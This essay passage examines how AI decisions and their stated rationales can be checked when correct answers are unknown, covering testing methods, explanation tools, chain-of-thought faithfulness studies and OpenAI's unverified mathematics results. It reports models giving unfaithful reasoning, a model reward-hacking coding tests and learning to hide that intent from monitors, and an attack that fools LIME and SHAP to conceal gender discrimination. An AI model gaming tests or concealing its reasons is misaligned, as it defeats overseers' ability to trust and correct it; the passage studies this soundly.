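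The engineers who want to know the sea level in 2060 have no such record. They will get one result, after they have built the wall. Climate projections also depend on how much greenhouse gas people emit, so scientists usually make projections for several possible levels of emissions. The tide gauge reading in 2060 will test only the projection for the emissions that occurred. The climate will be warmer than any in the instrumental record, so patterns that held in the twentieth century may not hold then.

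Scientists can still test climate models to some extent. They can run a model from 1900 and compare its results with the temperatures that followed, although this is weaker evidence if its developers adjusted the model to fit those temperatures. They can also compare old projections with later observations, as Zeke Hausfather and colleagues did in 2020 for 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten agreed with the observations, and 14 did once the researchers allowed for differences between the assumed and actual causes of warming, such as greenhouse gas levels. This is a good record, but it covers a period of modest warming and is less useful for judging predictions of, for example, how quickly an ice sheet might collapse.

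Much of the confidence in climate models therefore comes from the physical reasoning behind them. Water expands when it warms and carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, and both will still be true in 2060. A statistical model that continued the trend at the harbour's tide gauge might fit the past just as well, but an engineer would have less reason to rely on it once the ice began to melt faster. The physics also shows where the projections are weakest, since scientists understand the expansion of seawater much better than the break-up of ice sheets.

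### Testing programs without an oracle

Software engineers have long had to test programs whose correct output they don't know. Elaine Weyuker described the problem in 1982 in *On Testing Non-testable Programs*. Testers usually assume they have an *oracle*, a way to tell whether an output is correct. Weyuker pointed out that people often write a program because they don't know the answer. In other cases an oracle exists in theory, but using it would take too long.

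She suggested several ways to manage without one. Testers can try simple inputs whose answers they can work out, although a program may pass these and fail on harder ones, much as the Ariane software worked until the rocket flew differently. They can reject obviously wrong results, such as a forecast that the sea will rise by 300 metres by 2060, without knowing the right answer. They can also have other programmers write a second program for the same task and compare the outputs.

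If two programs give different yes-or-no answers to the same question, one of them must be wrong. So if two loan models disagree about 200 of 1,000 applicants, they make at least 200 mistakes between them, and at least one model makes 100 or more. The bank can learn this without waiting to see who repays. Agreement is less informative, because both models may make the same mistake. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote programs to the same specification. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Models trained on the same records have even more in common. Several of the methods used on the pneumonia data learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, so a hospital that compared them would have found that they agreed.

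Testers can also compare a program with itself. Nobody needs to know the sine of 29 degrees to know that it equals the sine of 151 degrees, and if a program gives different values for the two, it has a fault. T. Y. Chen and colleagues developed this idea in 1998 under the name *metamorphic testing*. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, and checks whether it does. For the bank and the hiring committee, the checks might include these:

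- An applicant's score should not fall if her income rises and nothing else changes.
- The decision should stay the same if only her name changes.
- The top candidate of 200 should stay on top if the committee removes the one ranked last.
- The ranking should not depend on the order in which the system receives the CVs.

The last check matters because researchers have found that language models asked to choose the better of two answers sometimes choose differently when the answers swap places. Position also influenced the shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right.

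Such checks can prove that a system is faulty, even in decisions with no correct answer, but passing them does not prove that the system is right. A program that refused every loan would pass both of the loan checks above. The checks also require someone to know in advance which relations should hold, as with the list of established risk factors in Liu and Yang's experiment.

### MYCIN and the blinded panel

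In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating serious infections. It often had to recommend drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism, and doctors disagreed about the best treatment even after it had been identified. An early evaluation was hard to interpret because the experts disagreed and knew which advice came from the computer. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore designed a blinded evaluation, described in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979).

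A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a more junior specialist, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case. They put these in a standard format and a random order, and sent them to eight specialists at other institutions. These evaluators did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable.

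| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or better (of 80) | Cases accepted by most evaluators (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 42.5–62.5% | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Junior specialist | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

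MYCIN's lead over the best Stanford specialist was small, 52 favourable ratings against 50, and came from only ten cases. But the study shows what a panel can add when an outcome is available but incomplete. Measured against the organisms that laboratories eventually identified (last column), the doctors who treated the patients did as well as anyone. This was partly because they prescribed several drugs at once, and in six cases they gave two or three when one or none would have been enough. The evaluators could take such overprescribing into account.

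The panel measured professional approval, and its members often disagreed. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, while the other four added a second drug until the organism was known and rejected MYCIN's advice, so no prescription could have won the approval of all eight. Blinding removed any prejudice for or against computers, but not mistakes that most specialists shared. A company could run a similar test by mixing the system's shortlist with those of several recruiters. It would learn whether experienced people find the system's choices acceptable, but if those people all overvalue confident candidates, their approval would show that the system does too.

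MYCIN could also explain its reasoning. It used several hundred rules, written with specialists, that each linked findings to a conclusion and gave the strength of the evidence. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows the program asking for information about a patient and the doctor typing the answers. The doctor could ask why the program needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would reply with the rules it was using. These replies were faithful to the program's reasoning because the same rules produced its advice.

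Yu and colleagues list this facility among MYCIN's capabilities but did not test it. The evaluators saw only prescriptions, so MYCIN could have earned a favourable rating by choosing a suitable drug for a bad reason. The evaluators who rejected penicillin could not find out whether MYCIN had considered the organisms they were worried about. Seeing the rules might have told them, but it would also have revealed which prescriber was the computer.

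### Marking the reasoning instead of the verdict

Panels are awkward for moral questions because two thoughtful people may reach opposite verdicts. *MoReBench* (2025) tests how language models reason about such questions without requiring a particular verdict. Experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases, about 23 for each. Some criteria concern whether an answer identifies the relevant moral considerations, and others whether it reasons clearly and supports its claims. Each criterion is weighted by importance, and a second person reviewed the list for each case.

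Suppose a nurse asks whether to tell a patient's family about a diagnosis he wants to keep secret. A rubric might give three points for recognising his right to confidentiality, two for asking whether the family is at risk of infection and one for suggesting she talk to him again. An answer that did the first two would get five of the six points, whether or not it recommended telling the family.

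A low score can mean that a model missed a consideration, or only that it didn't mention it. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) investigates whether existing tests underestimate what models can do. It asks language models to write rubrics for 100 of the MoReBench cases and checks how many of the experts' points the rubrics include. The best models captured 89 per cent. Like people, models that can list nearly all the considerations when asked may leave some out when they answer a question.

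The figure measures overlap with the experts' lists, which may be incomplete or wrong. Listing considerations is also easier than weighing them, and disagreements are usually about the weighing. Two members of a hiring committee who disagree about h-indexes and writing samples could each list the other's reasons. A rubric could still reveal that a system never considered the writing samples, which a ranking of candidates would not show. But a rubric scores only what the system writes, so a well-written answer could get full marks even if the system reached its verdict for other reasons.

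### Which gaps the substitutes fill

None of these methods works for every decision, because each replaces something different. The table compares the methods across the five reasons why a correct outcome may be unknown.

| Why the outcome is unknown | What can help | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The decision comes before the outcome | Scores for older or shorter forecasts made in the same way | Whether the method will still work over the longer period |
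| People see the outcome only for the chosen option | Lenient and strict decision-makers, or a randomised trial | The exact accuracy, unless someone approves nearly everyone |
| People disagree about the standard | Blinded panels and rubrics | Whose standard is right |
| The conditions have no precedent | Tests on altered or simulated inputs | How often the system will fail in conditions nobody thought to simulate |
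| The checker cannot work out the answer | Simple cases, second programs and checks on related outputs | Mistakes that pass all of these checks |

Rationales help least with the refused loans, where a trial can show which of two systems makes fewer mistakes even if both are opaque. They also help little when the checker cannot judge the reasons, as with move 37. They help most under new conditions. The two epidemic forecasts had the same record, and only their assumptions about how long people stay infectious showed which was more likely to fail. Durán's indicators of reliability might not have distinguished them either, since both forecasters could have been equally careful. When people disagree about the standard, a panel's vote shows only how many people liked the result, so a rationale helps by showing which standard the system applied.

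However, a rationale does not provide an error rate. Suppose an inspector reads the reasons for the bank's 400 refusals and finds that 30 were based on someone else's debts. Those refusals were unjustified, but some of the 30 people might have defaulted anyway, so the model's accuracy is still between 55.2 and 95.2 per cent. If the bank then lends to all 30 and 27 repay, it learns that 27 of the refusals were mistakes and three were correct by luck, which narrows the range to between 55.5 and 92.5 per cent.

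## Do stated rationales report what produced the decision?

The bank may never know how many of its 400 refusals were correct, but it can find out whether postcodes affected them by rerunning each application with a different postcode and seeing whether the decision changes. When the right answers are unknown, it is therefore easier to test whether a rationale is faithful than whether a decision is accurate, because the test only compares the rationale with the model's behavior. Researchers have run many such tests on post hoc explanations and on the reasoning that language models write out, and the rationales have often failed.

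### How LIME and SHAP score inputs

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one output at a time. For a loan applicant, it works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of her application, each with some of the details replaced.
2. Run the opaque model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give more weight to the copies that differ least from her real application.
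4. Find the simple weighted sum of a few inputs that best predicts those scores.

An input's importance is the number that multiplies it in this sum. The sum only has to match the model for applicants similar to this one, so the same input may get a different number for someone else.

LIME can expose a bad model. One classifier sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, and got 94 per cent right on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism group. As with the asthma rule, a reader could object to the use of these words without knowing the right answers.

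Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the bank's model uses only an applicant's debts and her credit limit with other lenders, and she has large debts and a high limit. SHAP needs the model's average score when it knows both facts, one of them or neither:

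| What the model knows | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.60 |
| Her credit limit | 0.70 |
| Her debts | 0.50 |
| Both facts | 0.43 |

A high limit raises the score by itself, perhaps because it means that other lenders trusted her. Once the model knows about her debts, the limit lowers the score, perhaps because she could easily borrow more. SHAP adds the facts in each possible order and averages the changes:

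- If the limit comes first, it changes the score by 0.70 − 0.60 = +0.10, and the debts then change it by 0.43 − 0.70 = −0.27.
- If the debts come first, they change the score by 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10, and the limit then changes it by 0.43 − 0.50 = −0.07.
- On average, the limit contributes (0.10 − 0.07) / 2 = +0.015 and the debts contribute (−0.27 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.185.

These contributions add up to −0.17, which is her score of 0.43 minus the average of 0.60. The calculation is easy with two inputs, but the pneumonia data has 46, which gives about 70 trillion combinations of known and unknown inputs, so programs usually estimate the contributions.

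### Why two methods can disagree

LIME can give a different result from the same four scores. Suppose it gives her real application a weight of 1, a copy with one fact replaced a weight of 1/2, and a copy with both replaced a weight of 1/4. The best-fitting sum then assigns −0.213 to her debts and −0.013 to her credit limit. According to LIME, the limit slightly hurt her, although SHAP found that it slightly helped. Neither result is a mistake. They differ because SHAP counts both orders equally, while LIME gives more weight to small changes from her actual application.

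Lundberg and Lee think the Shapley values are the right ones, and they prove that only these values meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, a missing input must get zero, and an input's value must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME breaks the first condition here because its contributions add up to about 0.45 for the applicant, while the model's output is 0.43.

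But the proof assumes that an explanation gives one number for each input. In this model, the effect of the credit limit depends on her debts, so one number can't describe it. She couldn't learn from either +0.015 or −0.013 that her score would average 0.50, enough for a loan, if she had other applicants' credit limits.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 of the 25 data scientists interviewed said they had often seen these methods disagree. One described two explanations of the same loan refusal that differed on whether bankruptcy had counted for or against refusing. The researchers also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

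LIME can also explain the same prediction differently from one run to the next, because it chooses the altered copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this mattered little in practice, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty.

### Testing explanations against the model

When explanations disagree, they can't all be complete, but the disagreement doesn't show which ones to reject. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found a way to rule some out. They studied methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, erasing what it had learned, and in another they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both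 cases.

Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps before and after the researchers randomised the model's weights. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. GradCAM passed both tests, as did plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly.

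A method can pass and still give wrong explanations, since a map may change with the model without showing what the model used. Failing is also less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test with constructed images, including some with two objects where only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version.

A harder test for an explanation is to distinguish models that make similar decisions for different reasons. In an attack that Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2019, a lending model decides real applications by gender but decides the artificial ones that LIME or SHAP creates by some harmless input. The explanation therefore lists that input and leaves out gender. A lender could use this to hide discrimination from an inspector.

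*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that uses only real cases. If an explanation names gender as the most important input to a decision about an applicant, the check selects the applicants most similar to that person in gender alone and tests whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision about that person. In one test on German credit data, explanations that correctly named gender scored 1.00 and those that named a decoy input scored 0.68. The true explanation scored higher in all ten comparisons, whereas two older measures, which alter inputs and measure the change in output, failed in half of theirs.

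These were favourable conditions, because each model depended on a single input and the researchers were testing their own method. The check also uses only a model's decisions. If two models decide every real case in the same way, any explanation gets the same score for both, even if it is true of only one. The check couldn't distinguish the X-ray model that relies on a patient's posture from the one that relies on signs of disease if that posture and those signs always occurred together. And if nearly everyone in a postcode is of the same race, it might not show whether the bank's model used postcode or race.

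### Planting hints in questions

Language models offer their own account of a decision, so researchers can test it directly. The usual method has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

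If a model switched its answer to B because of a user's remark but wrote only about chemistry in its reasoning, that reasoning was unfaithful. Young (2026) points out in *Lie to Me* that this is true even if the official answer is wrong, as it is for about 6.7 per cent of the questions in one widely used test. Faithfulness can therefore be checked even on questions that nobody can answer.

In an early experiment reported in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions so that the correct option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A for the next question and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. On a set of reasoning tasks, biases like this reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

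The models in that study had not learned to reason at length. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using six kinds of hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a visual pattern, while others gave the model information it should not have had. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. By Young's account, the unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward, the models used the hints more, but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

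Young applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 models whose weights are public, including DeepSeek-R1. The rate of mentioning the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's maker and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to mention hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 per cent) or to the user's opinion (53.9 per cent).

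The rates depend on what researchers count as mentioning a hint. In earlier work, Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 answers and got results up to 12.9 points apart. The difference between 89.9 per cent and Anthropic's 25 per cent is therefore not good evidence that models have become more than three times as faithful.

It also matters which text someone reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for words referring to a hint in 10,506 cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. The words appeared in the model's reasoning but not in the answer it gave the user in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. Someone who read only the answer would therefore usually miss a mention of the hint that they could have found in the reasoning. But a keyword search can't show whether the model admitted that the hint had influenced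 it. For example, "The user suggests B, but I should check" mentions the hint but still suggests that the model worked out the answer for itself.

### Testing decisions that have no right answer

MIT CSAIL's *When AIs explain themselves, how can we tell if they're lying?* describes a similar method by Katie Matton and colleagues that suits decisions about people. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a candidate's age, skills and gender. It then rewrites the question with one concept changed, and the researchers check whether the first model's answer changes. They compare the concepts that affected the answer with those its explanation mentioned.

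In one case, GPT-3.5 rated female candidates for a nursing job above male ones, even after researchers swapped the candidates' genders. Its explanations mentioned only age, skills and personal traits. The researchers could tell that these explanations were unfaithful without knowing who would have made the best nurse. The hiring committee could test its own system the same way.

The method has limits that would matter to the committee. The second model sometimes makes mistakes, and the method can underestimate the effect of a concept that is closely related to others. For example, if the committee changed a candidate's gender but left her membership of a women's sports club on her CV, the system might still treat her as a woman.

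All these tests are designed to detect influences that someone already suspects. A model that mentions nine in ten planted hints may still omit an influence nobody thought to test. The questions are also often easy enough for a model to answer without writing out its reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether answers depend on the written reasoning by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same after a step is removed or altered, the model probably didn't need that step. They found that how much answers depended on the written reasoning varied greatly from task to task, so a company can't assume that a model that uses its written reasoning in arithmetic also uses it to choose between job applicants.

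### Planting a known rule in a model

Even when researchers know that a hint changed an answer, they don't know everything else that contributed to it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Pando* by choosing the true reason in advance. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. Each copy received ten facts per case and followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of them. For example, a copy might break the policy only if oversight was low and nobody was keeping a log.

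A third of the copies learned to give their true rule as the reason for each decision, another third learned to give a false rule that used entirely different facts, and the rest learned to give no reason. An automated checker using two larger language models then received ten of a copy's decisions and predicted the other 90. In some runs it also received the copy's reasons, and in others it received the results of relevance patching, a method that estimates from a model's internal workings how much each fact affected the output.

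| What the checker saw | No reason taught | True reason taught | False reason taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% correct | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

True reasons improved the checker's predictions by almost nine points, and false ones made them about two points worse. The checker could compare the false rule with the ten decisions, which may have limited the damage, but it was still more likely than chance to name the irrelevant facts. Someone judging a single decision would have no other decisions to compare with the stated reason.

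Looking inside the model was the safer choice because it helped about as much when the model's stated reasons were false as when it gave none. However, most of the other tools for examining a model's internals gave no reliable benefit. Even with relevance patching, only about 61 per cent of predictions were correct when a rule used four facts and the model gave no reasons. Zhong and colleagues used small models and simple rules, and they expect real audits to be harder.

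### Why rewarding good reasoning can make it less informative

Developers who try to improve rationales by rewarding chains of thought that look sensible may train a model to hide what influenced its decisions. In a set-up like the MONA loan experiment, a model is rewarded for correct decisions and penalized if its reasoning mentions a forbidden input, such as a postcode. If postcodes help to predict repayment, the model gets the most reward by using them without mentioning them, even though a loan officer would want to know that it used them.

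In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed that a model they were training on programming tasks sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to cheat. They began to penalise those statements, and after enough training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intention in its chain of thought.

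In September 2026, OpenAI described trying to avoid this problem by hiding the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning, so that a model gets no direct reward for reasoning that looks good. Training the model to write acceptable answers could still change its reasoning indirectly, because the same network writes both. OpenAI has also reported that monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning, fell in GPT-6 Astra.

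Monitorability is a looser standard than faithfulness. A chain of thought can omit many influences on an answer and still reveal that the model plans to cheat, which is why Baker and colleagues think reading it is worthwhile. But Young reports a finding by Austin Meek and colleagues that a model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out important factors.

These findings make process supervision harder to defend, because it deliberately rewards reasoning. The danger, however, depends on what the reasoning is for. If an engineer wants a sea level forecast she can check line by line, developers can reward clear and correct steps, because she will judge the forecast by those steps. But if an inspector wants to know whether a lending model used postcodes, rewarding the model for giving acceptable reasons will make those reasons unreliable evidence of what it used.

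### When faithfulness matters

A valid proof supports its conclusion no matter how someone found it. A mathematician may guess a theorem and work out the proof a week later, and a computer can check the proof without any record of the guess. Likewise, if an engineer can confirm every measurement in a model's stated calculation and redo the arithmetic, the calculation supports its result whether or not the model added the numbers in that order.

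Further facts can undermine most reasons for decisions about people, though they cannot make a valid proof invalid. "She has ten years' experience and excellent references" may be true and still be a poor reason to hire someone whose licence has expired. A checker who reads only the stated reasons therefore relies on whoever chose them to have included everything important. Matton and colleagues found medical explanations that left out evidence with a large effect on the model's answer. A doctor could confirm every statement in such an explanation without learning that the answer depended heavily on the omitted evidence.

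A rationale that doesn't settle the question by itself can still help show what is missing if it reports the model's real reasons. If a model recommends a drug because of a test result that the doctor knows is unreliable, a rationale that reports this lets her discount the recommendation. An invented justification would hide the problem from her, though it may still point her to evidence she can assess herself.

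When a bank refuses a loan, its stated reason also serves as evidence of how it treated the applicant. "Your debts are too high for your income" is evidence of fair treatment only if the applicant's debts and income actually led to the refusal. If her postcode led to it instead, the bank might approve someone with the same debts and income who lives elsewhere.

Faithful rationales also matter for planning, as in Babic and Cohen's example of the two pilots. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her debts, but the model was using her postcode, paying off the debts won't help her.

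For some questions, a model can produce a rationale that is faithful by design. Qing Lyu and colleagues had a language model translate a question into a short computer program, which a computer then ran to get the answer. Because the program produces the answer, anyone who can read it can check the method. However, it may not show why the model chose that method, and nobody can write a program that picks "the best candidate" until the hiring committee has agreed on what that means.

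### Auditing the values that a rationale expresses

*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) argues that rationales can be useful evidence even if a model invents them after its decision. People who hold an official to account judge the explanation she gives, since they can't observe her thoughts. Nguyen and colleagues want to treat an AI system's explanations the same way, without claiming that the system is morally responsible. On their view, even an invented rationale shows which norms the system prioritizes, and an auditor can trace those norms to its training. The auditor is like the appeals court in Babic and colleagues' argument, which reviews a judge's written reasons.

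Researchers trained three language models on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating from a collection based on Reddit discussions. One version of each model learned the original rules and another learned reversed ones that favoured self-interest. The researchers then gave the models dilemmas, such as whether an auditor should reveal that executives had interfered in a decision. Two of the researchers classified a sample of the models' rationales without knowing which version had written them.

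Without special instructions, the ordinary version of one model, LLaMA, cited safety rules in 40 per cent of its rationales and moral principles in another 40 per cent. The version trained on the reversed rules cited self-interest in 85 per cent. Its rationales often mentioned protecting someone's reputation, and they used talk of "boundaries" to justify keeping secrets. Many such rationales would give an auditor good reason to examine the training data, whether or not those considerations had produced each decision.

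But instructions easily changed the rationales. When told to value honesty and fairness, every LLaMA version appealed only to moral principles, including the one trained on self-interest. Given the opposite instruction, the ordinary version appealed to self-interest 85 per cent of the time. Such instructions could also change the decisions, so the changed rationales did not necessarily hide the real reasons. Still, an auditor would need to see a system's instructions and compare its stated reasons with what it did. The models trained on reversed rules also tended to state their position most explicitly and consistently, which could make their reasons more persuasive to anyone who judged them by clarity.

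Auditing a system's stated rationales is better at finding bad norms than at showing that the system follows good ones. If a lending model's rationales repeatedly mention applicants' accents, the bank has found a problem, even if accents never changed a decision. If the rationales mention only debts and income, the bank still has to test whether those factors determined the decisions. It can look for people it approved who had the same debts and income as someone it refused. If there are many, the stated reason for the refusal was at best incomplete. The bank can learn this without knowing whether any of the applicants would repay.

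## Do rationales help a checker find errors?

Even a faithful rationale doesn't help a checker who can't find the mistake in it. Suppose a model forecasts the sea level at the harbour and gives two pages of reasons. If the engineer can confirm them in ten minutes, she doesn't have to make the forecast herself. If checking them takes as long as making her own forecast, or requires knowledge of ice sheets that she lacks, she may judge the forecast by how sensible it sounds. Some rationales take far more work to check than others, and they take the least when a computer can check them.

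### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematician who uses Lean writes some definitions, a statement and a proof of the statement. A small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, she might define an even number as twice a whole number, then write the two numbers as 2j and 2k and their sum as 2(j + k). The kernel would confirm that the sum fits the definition. Its check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. If she leaves a gap, she has to mark it with the word "sorry", which anyone can search for.

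Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to read it to know that the statement follows. Someone still has to read the statement, because Lean can't check what its author meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 gives 0. Someone who writes "a − b = 0" to mean that a and b are equal has written only that a is no larger than b. Lean will accept a correct proof of this, and the author may think she has proved that a and b are equal.

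People also have to check originality. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean proof. The proofs contained no "sorry", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

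### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. They came from an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Checking the rest requires reading the manuscripts.

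OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that ruined its main argument, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The company said its own audit had found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, whereas Infobae credited outside experts. The proof checker Lean would have rejected the faulty argument, provided the Lean version followed the written one.

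Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he worries about the ones without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, thought seven were relevant, and found only one with formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The writer also asked ChatGPT about the results, and its reply, which itself needs checking, called at least one of them "a serious hallucination".

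Three withdrawals in a day don't establish an error rate, because an expert may need weeks to read one manuscript. An earlier test shows how often unformalised proofs can fail. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. Systems such as GPT-5.2 Pro produced confident-sounding proofs of all ten, but only two passed expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI tried a newer internal model on the problems and thought at least six of its proofs were probably correct, though mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review. The model behind the October manuscripts is more capable, so its error rate may be much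 lower.

### When Lean checks a different proof or a different claim

OpenAI's most famous result that autumn was a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then compared the Lean proof with the written paper and found that they did not match. Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem. Hindustan Times's *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI suggested its models might have found two different proofs.

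In that case, the paper is an unfaithful rationale for a result that is probably correct. Readers can rely on Lean if they only want to know whether the theorem is true, but those who want to learn why, or use the method elsewhere, may spend months on an argument that no computer has checked.

The formal statement can also be weaker than the public claim. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, and described this as part of another famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes unless the author also proves further properties. If the post is right, the announcement would be misleading even if every step of the proof were valid. In a second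 post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the blogger says that a group of physicists who assessed the main result mostly checked that the Lean version matches the claims in ordinary language, which Lean can't check itself.

Formal proof could help with a few parts of ordinary decisions. A bank might be able to prove that no applicant's score falls when her income rises, instead of testing this on a sample of applications. Like the tests, the proof would not show that any particular refusal was right.

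### When accurate advice does not improve decisions

Outside mathematics and software, the checker is usually a person with limited time. Several experiments have found that giving such checkers an accurate system does not reliably improve their decisions.

Max Schemmer and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with hotel reviews that Buijsman uses to argue against reliabilism. Participants answered first and could change their answers after seeing those of a program that was 86 per cent accurate. By Buijsman's account, participants were 55.5 per cent accurate without the program and 53.9 per cent accurate with it. When they disagreed with the program, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time.

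Their stubbornness, which he blames for the result, can't fully explain it. If people had deferred to the program in 28 per cent of disagreements regardless of who was right, their accuracy should have risen by 0.28 × (86 − 55.5), or about 8.5 percentage points. Either the program was less than 86 per cent accurate on the reviews in the experiment, or people deferred to it mainly when it was wrong.

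Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was right 85 per cent of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75 per cent of the time. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests that they had stopped checking. More experienced recruiters did better than others with the weaker system and worse with the stronger one.

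Telling people how accurate a system is may not help them much either. In a 2019 experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues, people who had read that a model was 95 per cent accurate agreed with it 81 per cent of the time, while those who had read that it was 60 per cent accurate still agreed with it 75 per cent of the time.

### Explanations that make checking easier

A rationale might help by showing people when to follow the system and when to overrule it. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this with mazes. An AI system suggested which exit a maze led to, and some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted. Solving a hard maze takes a long time, but anyone can follow a highlighted route and see whether it goes through a wall. The highlighted route made people less likely to accept wrong answers in hard mazes. It made little difference in easy ones, which people could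 solve almost as quickly as they could check the route.

In their 2023 paper *In Search of Verifiability*, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue from results like these that explanations improve decisions only when they let a person verify the system's answer. The route through the maze allows this, but a list of important words in a hotel review does not, because knowing that the program relied on the word "luxury" doesn't show whether the reviewer stayed at the hotel.

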